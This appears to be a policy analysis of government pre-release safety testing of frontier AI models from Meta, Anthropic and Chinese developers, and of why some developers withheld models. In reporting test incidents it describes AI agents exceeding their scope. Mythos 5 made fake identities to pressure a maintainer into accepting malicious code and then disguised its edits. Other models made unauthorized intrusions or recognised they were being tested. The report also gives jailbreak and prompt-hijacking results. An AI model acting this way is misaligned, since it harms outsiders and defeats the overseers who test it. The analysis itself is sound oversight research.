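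Muse Spark was high risk before Meta added safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says the company's researchers could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons without them. The model did substantially better than human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk decided that the safeguards were good enough, after consulting the legal and policy teams.

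Meta's main published evidence for Muse Spark's biological safeguards is how often the model refuses dangerous requests. On one set of biology questions, it refused 98 percent, compared with 95.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The comparison probably favors Meta, because it tested its own finished product but tested its rivals' models through APIs, without the extra protections in the rivals' consumer apps.

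Other results in the report support having an outside check. An automated attacker that adapted over several turns of conversation got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 37.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 31.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta also thought the model might help highly skilled groups develop novel biological weapons, but it put off a full assessment of that risk until a future release required one. Government specialists with access to classified weapons information would be well placed to make that assessment.

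Meta did let private outsiders test Muse Spark. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, found that the model recognized it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Meta looked for this effect in 20 evaluations and found evidence of it in three, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or influenced the decision to release.

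Meta dated the report 28 April, 20 days after it launched the model. Google had taken 22 days to publish its first, much shorter card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike Google, Meta summarized its safety findings on launch day. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, the company ran only a targeted subset of the tests on a later version, Contemplating, which reasons for longer and coordinates several copies of the model.

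On 9 July Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, this time with an API. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) adds hacking to the areas in which the company could not rule out high risk before safeguards. The model solved 92.9 percent of the practice break-ins in the Cybench benchmark, up from 65.4 percent for its predecessor. It was much weaker on harder tasks. On CyberGym, the benchmark of known software vulnerabilities, it scored 59 percent, compared with 81.8 percent for GPT-5.5. On ExploitGym it scored 0.8 percent, compared with 14.8 percent for GPT-5.5.

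The safeguards also improved. Meta reran one jailbreak test on both versions, and the success rate fell from 25.2 percent to 0.5 percent, the same rate as GPT-5.5. Meta could evidently fix a serious weakness in three months, with or without government help.

### Did either government test Meta's models?

The safety reports on Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 have sections on outside testing, but neither mentions a government test in its summary or table of contents. The US government probably did not test Muse Spark before its release, since according to the June reporting, officials were still asking for an agreement eleven weeks after the launch. Muse Spark 1.1 came out about two weeks after that reporting. CAISI could have tested it under an agreement that Meta signed in between, or informally during the talks, but there is no good evidence that it did.

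The British evidence is less clear about whether Meta shared models before release. Neither Politico in 2024 nor CEPA in 2026 listed Meta among the companies that did, though Narayan's "all the frontier companies" may include it. The institute could have tested any of the Llama models after release without asking, and some may be among the 30 or more models it had tested by October 2025.

### From the June pressure to the August framework

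Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 on the same day that OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available after waiting for White House clearance. Officials had less reason to worry about Meta's model because it scored lower on hacking tests. Still, Meta could not rule out that the model would substantially help attackers if it had no safeguards, and the public had only the company's word that the safeguards worked.

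On 4 August Meta attended the White House meeting on the new testing framework. According to Nolan, the companies there agreed to the arrangement, so Meta appears to have accepted some form of government review within six weeks of the June report. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, so outsiders could not check what Meta had accepted.

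It is unclear whether Meta also signed the CAISI agreement that Brennan had said was coming. The agreement and the framework are not interchangeable, because the June order that led to the framework selects models only by their hacking ability. Such a rule would miss a model like Muse Spark, whose biological risk Meta rated high and whose hacking ability it rated below that of its rivals.

### Why Meta may have held back

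Meta never publicly refused an American test in 2026, but it did not fully explain why it took longer than its rivals. Its other statements and choices make some explanations more likely than others.

The best evidence suggests that Meta had not signed with CAISI because it was concerned about delays. In late July Zuckerberg told the Wall Street Journal that a review of 30 or 60 days "may not sound like that much" but was meaningful in such a fast-moving field, according to Quartz (2026). In an August essay he argued that delaying a model by even a month would add significant risk to American leadership over China. He made both remarks after the June pressure and was talking about government reviews in general, so they are only indirect evidence of Meta's reasons.

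A month's delay might matter to Meta because it releases models often. It released Muse Spark in April, version 1.1 in July, version 1.3 in September and a more capable model, Muse Wonder, in October. Waiting 30 days for a review before each of the three later releases would have taken up about half of the six months between the first release and the last.

But a test need not add that much time. Meta gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small share of its users before the full release, and it gave Muse Spark 1.1 to a small group of outside users before launch. Government testers could have worked during those periods. Meta had also built helpful-only versions of both models, the kind testers most often need, for its own evaluations. Testing would still take staff time and carry a risk of leaks. The Next Web suggested that Meta might not want to show the government its technology early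 when it was spending so heavily on it, but the five developers that signed had similar secrets to protect.

Zuckerberg has also resisted stronger government oversight. In May, he, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks persuaded the White House to shelve the first version of the order on model reviews, according to people who spoke to Semafor. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) also gives Zuckerberg and Sacks a key role. In August, Zuckerberg spoke to Trump by phone about a proposed independent body that would test advanced models before wide release. Politico's sources disagreed about the call, according to The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Another person said Trump had placed the call and Zuckerberg only wanted the body's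 members to share the president's light-touch approach.

Opposition to regulation can't be the whole explanation, because Musk lobbied against the same order about two weeks after xAI signed with CAISI. Someone who opposes regulation may still join a voluntary scheme, perhaps to make a stricter one less likely.

Meta's history suggests that it prefers rules that it writes or helps to shape. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. In contrast, Meta wrote its own framework and published long reports on applying it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg also had a part in the pact Trump made with the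 AI industry in September 2026.

Meta's 2024 reason for declining the British test no longer applies. Nick Clegg, Kaplan's predecessor, said then that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Two years later the American government made the request, and Meta was the last large American developer to agree.

Meta may have gone without an agreement partly because it trusted its own tests, which led it to conclude that both Muse Spark models were safe to release. But its researchers had found that both models posed high risk before safeguards were applied, so the decision to release rested almost entirely on how well the safeguards worked. UK AISI had found more than a dozen problems with OpenAI's safeguards, even though OpenAI had also tested them itself, so Meta had good reason to expect that government testers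 would find problems with its safeguards too.

There is little evidence that Meta has concealed its models' dangers. A company trying to do so would be unlikely to publish a high-risk finding or Apollo's unflattering result. In early August Meta also disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. The Information reported that Irregular, an outside firm running the test, had accidentally given the model internet access. The model then exploited a flaw it found in an online service and made unauthorized changes. Irregular called this a mistake in setting up the test and said the model had not escaped from a secure environment.

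The incident is better evidence about Meta's tests than about its honesty. A model that scored below 1 percent on ExploitGym had found and used a vulnerability in a real service. The service may have been poorly defended, but the low score was weak evidence that the model was harmless outside a benchmark. An independent tester could have helped Meta judge how far to trust such scores, but only if it tested the model in realistic conditions.

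Meta might have stayed away from government tests during the Llama years because anyone could test its open-weight models after release. That can't explain the delay in 2026, when Meta's most capable models were closed. Open weights could matter again with Muse Wonder. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta has not said whether it will release the model's weights, and that it published no benchmarks to support its claim that the model matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work.

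If Meta's claim is right, Muse Wonder is the kind of closed, state-of-the-art model that the August framework reportedly covers, and Meta would have been expected to offer it for review. It is unclear whether officials saw it before release. If Meta later publishes the weights, it would also need a new safety assessment. Its assessment of Muse Spark left out malicious fine-tuning, in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals, because users did not have the weights.

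## Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute

Meta was slow to accept government tests. Anthropic had been giving models to UK AISI since 2024, but in September 2026 it withheld its most powerful one.

On 1 September, Anthropic released one model in two versions, as it had in June, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Fable 5.1 went to the public, and Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, went only to vetted users, all of them American organizations at launch. The company said it was working with the US government to add partners in the US and abroad "as quickly as possible".

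UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before the launch, and Anthropic gave no reason. The Financial Times first reported the lack of access about a week later. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier AI in future.

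Anthropic had also left the institute out in 2024, when it released Claude 3 without giving the British testers enough time, although press reports called the Mythos 5.1 release the first such case. The two had worked closely since then. UK AISI's blog lists tests of a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 and of Mythos Preview, an early model in the Mythos family, in April 2026. In late July the institute was testing Mythos 5 with its hacking safeguards switched off.

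### What the British testers missed

British testers could still use Fable 5.1 as any customer could, but this would have taught them little about the model's hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as the older Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, because Opus 4.8 answers most of the requests that the safeguards block.

The underlying model was much stronger. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working attacks. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. The test leaves out some of the browser's defenses, so attacks on real users would be harder.

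American testers did examine the model. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, looked at whether it could speed up AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's assessment that this risk was low. Three private firms attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards. One, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and obtained working exploits in four sessions, each time with help from a weaker model.

It is less certain that CAISI tested Mythos 5.1. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that the model went only to "US vetting organisations". But Anthropic's phrase, "a set of US organisations", describes users of the model, who need not be testers. The US government probably still tested it, because in June Anthropic had promised American officials expanded early access to models like this one.

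OpenAI made the opposite choice that week, releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model, on 3 September after UK AISI had tested it. OpenAI rates Astra's hacking capability as "critical", so UK AISI was not limited to testing less dangerous models.

When journalists asked about Anthropic, the Cabinet Office pointed to the Astra test. The government had refused in January to say which models the institute tested, but it was willing to name a test that reflected well on the institute. If the government names only the tests that go ahead, the public will usually learn from journalists about tests that don't.

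### The July incident

Anthropic gave no explanation, so an obvious suspicion was that the company had been upset by the institute's last report on one of its models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, described how AI agents in a hacking test had targeted real people.

The institute had asked seven models to break into simulated computer networks, and ran the exercise 122 times. It left the models connected to the internet and switched off the developers' hacking classifiers, as was normal when measuring a model's full capability. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour.

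Investigators found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

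The institute found no real-world harm and accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. The agents had no instructions to leave outsiders alone, and nobody monitored the runs live. The institute also could not tell when the agent knew it was dealing with real people. The gap between the two developers' models, nine runs against one, is less certain than it looks because some agents reused each other's accounts, so their runs were not independent.

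Under the theory of concealment, this report and the refusal may be connected, because a developer with something to hide would keep the American test, whose results have lately stayed private, and drop the British one, as Anthropic seemed to have done.

But no public evidence links the incident to the refusal, and Anthropic's other conduct does not look like concealment. In the system card it released with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about its models' conduct in hacking tests. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in an outside tester's secure environment to read files it should not have reached. On 23 October the company published its own study of the July incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside a separate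 British one. The two organizations were therefore still cooperating on an embarrassing result.

Anthropic might instead have lost confidence in the institute's security after an agent reached real people from inside a British government test. On 1 October the institute described changes to its test environment and the work that remained. But nobody involved has given this as a reason, and OpenAI let the same testers examine Astra about a month after the incident.

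OpenAI's choice also shows that cooperating with the institute has a downside for the developer. On 28 September the institute reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### The White House request

A better explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

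A senior administration official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment on the reports.

The date of the request is not public, and a request made after 1 September could not explain a decision made before it. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos 5.1. Politico reported more cautiously that the company appeared to have agreed so far.

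The launch suggests that American officials were involved from the start. Anthropic was already coordinating access with the government on 1 September, and the two had developed one of the programs for vetting users together. The limits on Mythos 5.1 also followed an earlier pattern. When the June export controls ended, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to American organizations that the government had approved, while foreign partners waited. The same cyber office had joined in asking OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC's sources said in July that the administration was now dictating who could use the strongest models, although the White House still described participation as voluntary.

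The Astra test is hard to reconcile with a policy that covered every new frontier model. Perhaps American officials had finished with Astra before the British began, or perhaps they applied the policy less consistently than the official claimed. Astra was also about to be released publicly, so keeping it from British testers would have protected American systems for only a few days, whereas Mythos 5.1 was going to stay restricted.

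The official's reason is somewhat persuasive for a model like Mythos 5.1. Government testers usually want the version with the fewest safeguards, which is also the most dangerous one to lose, and the July incident had shown that a test can go wrong. The reason is much less persuasive for models about to go on sale worldwide, because a small team of testers in an allied government endangers American networks far less than millions of customers do.

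### Why the refusal says little about the model

The request changes what outsiders can infer from the missing test. In the earlier example of a developer that would act on a bad result, testing cost 5. The expected gain from testing was 5.92 for a developer that saw a 2 percent chance of danger and would be 13.6 for one that saw a 10 percent chance, so both would take the test.

Now suppose that the developers' home government asks them not to take the test, and that they see a 30 percent chance that it will punish defiance with a halt costing 40. This adds an expected cost of 12, which raises the cost of the test to 17, and both developers decline. Because they decline despite their different estimates of the danger, an outsider cannot tell the confident developer from the worried one. Only a developer that saw a danger above about 14 percent would defy the request, and it could take the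 American test instead.

Anthropic had reason to take such a threat seriously after the June export controls, and one of its aims since then had been to get Mythos models to partners abroad. On 9 September, as the reports about the missing test appeared, its head of public sector business, Teresa Carlson, said the goal was for "our five eye community" to have all the company's tools (FedScoop, 2026). The Five Eyes are an intelligence-sharing group made up of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Anthropic would be unlikely to say this if it wanted to shut British officials out.

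The decision was still Anthropic's. By most accounts the White House asked the company rather than ordering it, and the company could have explained its decision. It told customers that Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organizations, but the public learned from a newspaper that the British institute had not tested the model. The public waited about three weeks for the likely reason, much less time than it waited for Google's explanation of the Gemini 2.5 Pro test, but the reason came from Politico's sources, not from Anthropic. Anthropic may not have felt free to mention a private request from the government.

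The refusal is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic was overconfident or hiding something, but the gap in testing is not harmless. The request applied to new frontier models, so it was most likely to keep British testers from the models they had most reason to examine. American testing fills only part of the gap, because the federal review set up in June covers just hacking and the American center does not have to publish its findings.

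The case also shows that two governments' testing schemes can compete. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, and they published a joint evaluation as recently as July 2026. Yet the American government used its influence over American companies to get access first, and Britain had no comparable influence because none of the developers involved depends on a British license. A developer that lets one government test a model may therefore have to refuse another. Counting the governments with access agreements would overstate how many can see a given model.

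### The reversal and what followed

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position after the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Butcher reported that the change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

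Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute would keep testing the most powerful models before release. He was "very confident" of this but did not present the arrangement as permanent. He told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). There is nothing in the public accounts to suggest that the White House could not make the same request again.

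It is also unclear how many models the institute missed. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported on 25 September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The only new Anthropic model named in the article is Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September, the same day as OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Opus 5.5 is therefore probably the second model, but the evidence is thin, since the headline is only that the companies "could" withhold models and Stan's account, also from 25 September, names only Mythos 5.1. Whether OpenAI kept Sol and Luna from the British testers is unknown.

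If Anthropic had declined only because of the request, it should have resumed submitting models once the request ended. Its next models at this level were Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's was GPT-6.2 Astra. There is no public confirmation that the institute received any of the three before release, or that it ever received Mythos 5.1. As of 25 November, the institute's blog had no evaluation of any of the four models.

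That silence is weak evidence of a refusal. The institute published its findings on the first Astra 25 days after OpenAI released it, so in late November it might still have been preparing reports on the newest models. It also does not publish the results of every test.

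## Chinese and open-weight models, tested only after release

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from a British institute that had been testing its models for two years. Chinese developers have never had such an arrangement with the British or American government. Britain intended from the start to limit its scheme to like-minded countries, and the United States has announced agreements only with American companies. There is no public sign that either government asked a Chinese developer for a pre-release test, so the lack of one is not evidence of the developer's motives.

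Both governments test Chinese models anyway, because they need no permission to use a public product or published weights.

### The Kimi K3 test

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The independent evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked it third in overall ability, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). A week after the launch, the British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint study of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

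They used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts at the network, with up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt.

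The testers compared Kimi K3 with the strongest American closed models and with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that another Chinese company, Z.ai, had released in June. The American models' average on ExploitBench comes from ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of press coverage.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full takeovers in ten attempts |
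|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American models | 76% | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 11 | 0 |

On ExploitBench, the leading American models ran their own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, training a model on another model's answers, may explain the gap. That is plausible because American safeguards block many of the hacking answers that would be useful for distillation.

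The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The scores therefore understate how useful Kimi K3 is to an ordinary criminal, who can use its full ability but only a restricted version of the American models.

The results are less precise than they appear in the table. The testers ran only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But a low success rate gives little protection when attempts are cheap. UK AISI put the cost of one attempt by GLM-5.2 at about $46, so ten would cost about $460.

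### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek (R1, an updated R1, and V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the hacking and software engineering tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

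DeepSeek's safeguards were also much weaker. With a common jailbreak, its most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

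Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented these results as evidence that "American AI dominates". CAISI is part of his department, so it has a reason to choose tests that favor that conclusion. In its next DeepSeek study, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) committed to its benchmarks in advance. It ran the new model, V4 Pro, on rented cloud computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of the company's own scores to check for mistakes.

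CAISI combined the results into one score by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro makes its odds about 12 times as high, so it would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

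V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a set of difficult science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96 percent, but only 32 percent on practice hacking tasks, where GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent. Overall, CAISI placed V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model looked about as good as models only two months old. DeepSeek could create that impression without falsifying anything, by choosing which results to report, as interested parties do in Milgrom's games of persuasion.

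### What a late test can change

The table shows when government findings appeared relative to the weights.

| Model | Weights published | Government findings published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | a month or less |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 4 days early |
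| GLM-5.3 | late August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | about 3 weeks |

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it alone controls who can use the model. If a test goes badly, the developer can add safeguards, keep the model on its own servers or not release it at all. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that publishing the weights ends these options for good. Users can then remove the safeguards, copy the model and run it where nobody can monitor them.

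Findings that come after release can still help companies avoid a model that is easy to hijack and help defenders learn which attacks to prepare for. A developer that expects a public test might also take more care before release, but this incentive is weak for hacking ability because a high score can be good advertising. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's hacking scores itself.

Kimi K3 is an intermediate case because the governments published their findings one week after the product launched but four days before Moonshot released the weights. Moonshot could still have changed its plans, but it had little reason to, since the testers had found the model well behind the frontier. Even if they had found a serious danger, they had no agreement with Moonshot and no authority over it.

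Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, said this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly delayed weights for safety reasons, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). In the model's documentation, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai acknowledges that the model's hacking ability developed faster than the company expected.

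Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that, by Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78 percent. Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. That limit could work on Z.ai's own servers, but not on copies run by people who download the weights.

Z.ai then published the weights. On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported that simple techniques got around its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers also found a large gain in ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than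 twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at writing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

Z.ai had its model tested privately for two weeks before release, and so was more cautious than Moonshot. But Z.ai chose the testers, and the model still came out with weak safeguards. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview, which had comparable skills, to selected partners. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the developer least worried about publishing an ability determines whether it becomes public.

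### Testing inside China

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a company to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. The assessments mostly cover illegal and politically forbidden content. The rules govern services offered to the public inside China, so they do not clearly apply to weights published for foreigners to download.

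The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, does the closest Chinese equivalent of the two institutes' work. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT published results in July 2025 for 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated nine medium risk and four lower, which leaves two above medium. Companies take part through an industry alliance, and CAICT anonymizes most of the reported results. Participation appears to be voluntary, and there is no good evidence that Chinese law requires a test for hacking or weapons risks before a company publishes a model's weights.

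*China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, July 2026) reported that policy analysts expected Beijing to tighten its rules as Chinese models caught up. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions would slow the models' spread, but they would also deprive British and American testers of weights they now use without asking permission.

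### The American exemption

The August testing framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models for now. The exemption applies to models rather than companies, so OpenAI would offer its strongest closed models for review but not gpt-oss, its open-weight model. The exemption also covers Meta's Llama models and the open-weight models from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, France's Mistral AI, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The American companies that signed agreements with CAISI may still submit open-weight models under those agreements.

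One argument for the exemption is that a delay for review harms a small developer more than a large one, because the small developer is often trying to catch up. Another is that testers' time is better spent where their findings can change more. Live in the Future's *The Government Will Test Every Major AI Model Before Release* made this second argument about CAISI's agreements in May 2026. After release, nobody can repair or withdraw an open-weight model. The same article notes that thousands of outside researchers can examine published weights, a kind of testing that closed models never get.

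Once an open-weight model is released, no one controls access to it, so a test could prevent harm only before release, while the developer still does. By this reasoning, a dangerous open-weight model needs an early test more than a dangerous closed one does. Nolan also reported the objection that the exemption leaves out the Chinese releases that worry Washington most.

Including open-weight models in a voluntary framework would probably not have brought in the Chinese ones, which weakens that objection. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, and would have little reason to show an unreleased model to American intelligence officials. The exemption therefore mainly affects Western developers, whose open-weight models are currently weaker.

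This could change if American developers build an open-weight model that can compete on price and performance. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported in November that the United States lacked such a model and recommended building one. It would fall under the exemption even if it matched the best closed models.

### How far behind the models are

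Estimates of the gap range from about four to eight months. CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro covers five subjects, including mathematics and science. UK AISI looked only at hacking and found in July that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. After GLM-5.3 came out, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used the research group Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and found that the model matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

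Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, just over four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. The two studies' results probably differ because Barry's index combines many tests, while Anthropic concentrated on building complete attacks, the skill that had led it to restrict Mythos Preview. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Anthropic had released the stronger Mythos 5 to selected users.

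These models are also widely used, although nobody has a reliable count of users. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, in the year to July 2026, according to Xinhua. The figure covers only open models, and one company may download the same model many times. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) counted more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the site. A test of the original model may not apply to a modified version, especially one altered to remove its refusals. The House committees found that American companies already used Chinese models widely but that much of this use was hard to trace.

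A recent attack on South Korean banks suggests that attackers do not need the best model. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks, reportedly with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek V4 Pro had done worse than GLM-5.2 in the British hacking tests. Press accounts do not establish how much the AI contributed, and the banks may have had weak defenses.

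Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used them to fend off OpenAI's escaped agents in July. The delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones also gives defenders time. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before comparable models became freely available.

The published tests cover hacking more thoroughly than other abilities. Neither the Kimi K3 study nor CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro measured whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. UK AISI warns that its estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking does not carry over to other abilities, so these models may be closer to the frontier in biology.

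The hacking tests show that being four to eight months behind does not make a model safe, but also that one government review could gain only a little time. If Z.ai had accepted a 30-day review from the day it announced GLM-5.3, the weights would have come out about two weeks later than they did. Persuading the company never to publish them would have gained more time, but only until another developer released an equally good model. The best ExploitBench score for an open-weight model rose from 24 percent in June to 32 percent in July and, on Z.ai's own figures, to 54 percent in August.

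## Which developers declined, and why

As far as is publicly known, nobody offered Z.ai or Moonshot a voluntary test. The large American developers could choose whether to be tested, and the table shows what each did. The dates are for American agreements, because Britain does not announce its own. The last column gives the explanation that best fits each developer's record: concealment, overconfidence, or outside causes such as cost, haste, distrust or a government's request.

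| Developer | American agreement | Known to have submitted before release | Withheld or submitted late | Stated reason | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024 | o1, ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra | Early 2024 models (Britain) | None | Unclear |
| Anthropic | August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 | Claude 3, Mythos 5.1 and possibly Opus 5.5 (Britain) | Claude 3: testing is hard to arrange. Others: none | Outside causes |
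| Google | May 2026 | Gemini Ultra, Gemini 3, 3.5 Flash Cyber | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Britain, late) | The first release was "experimental" | Outside causes, mainly haste |
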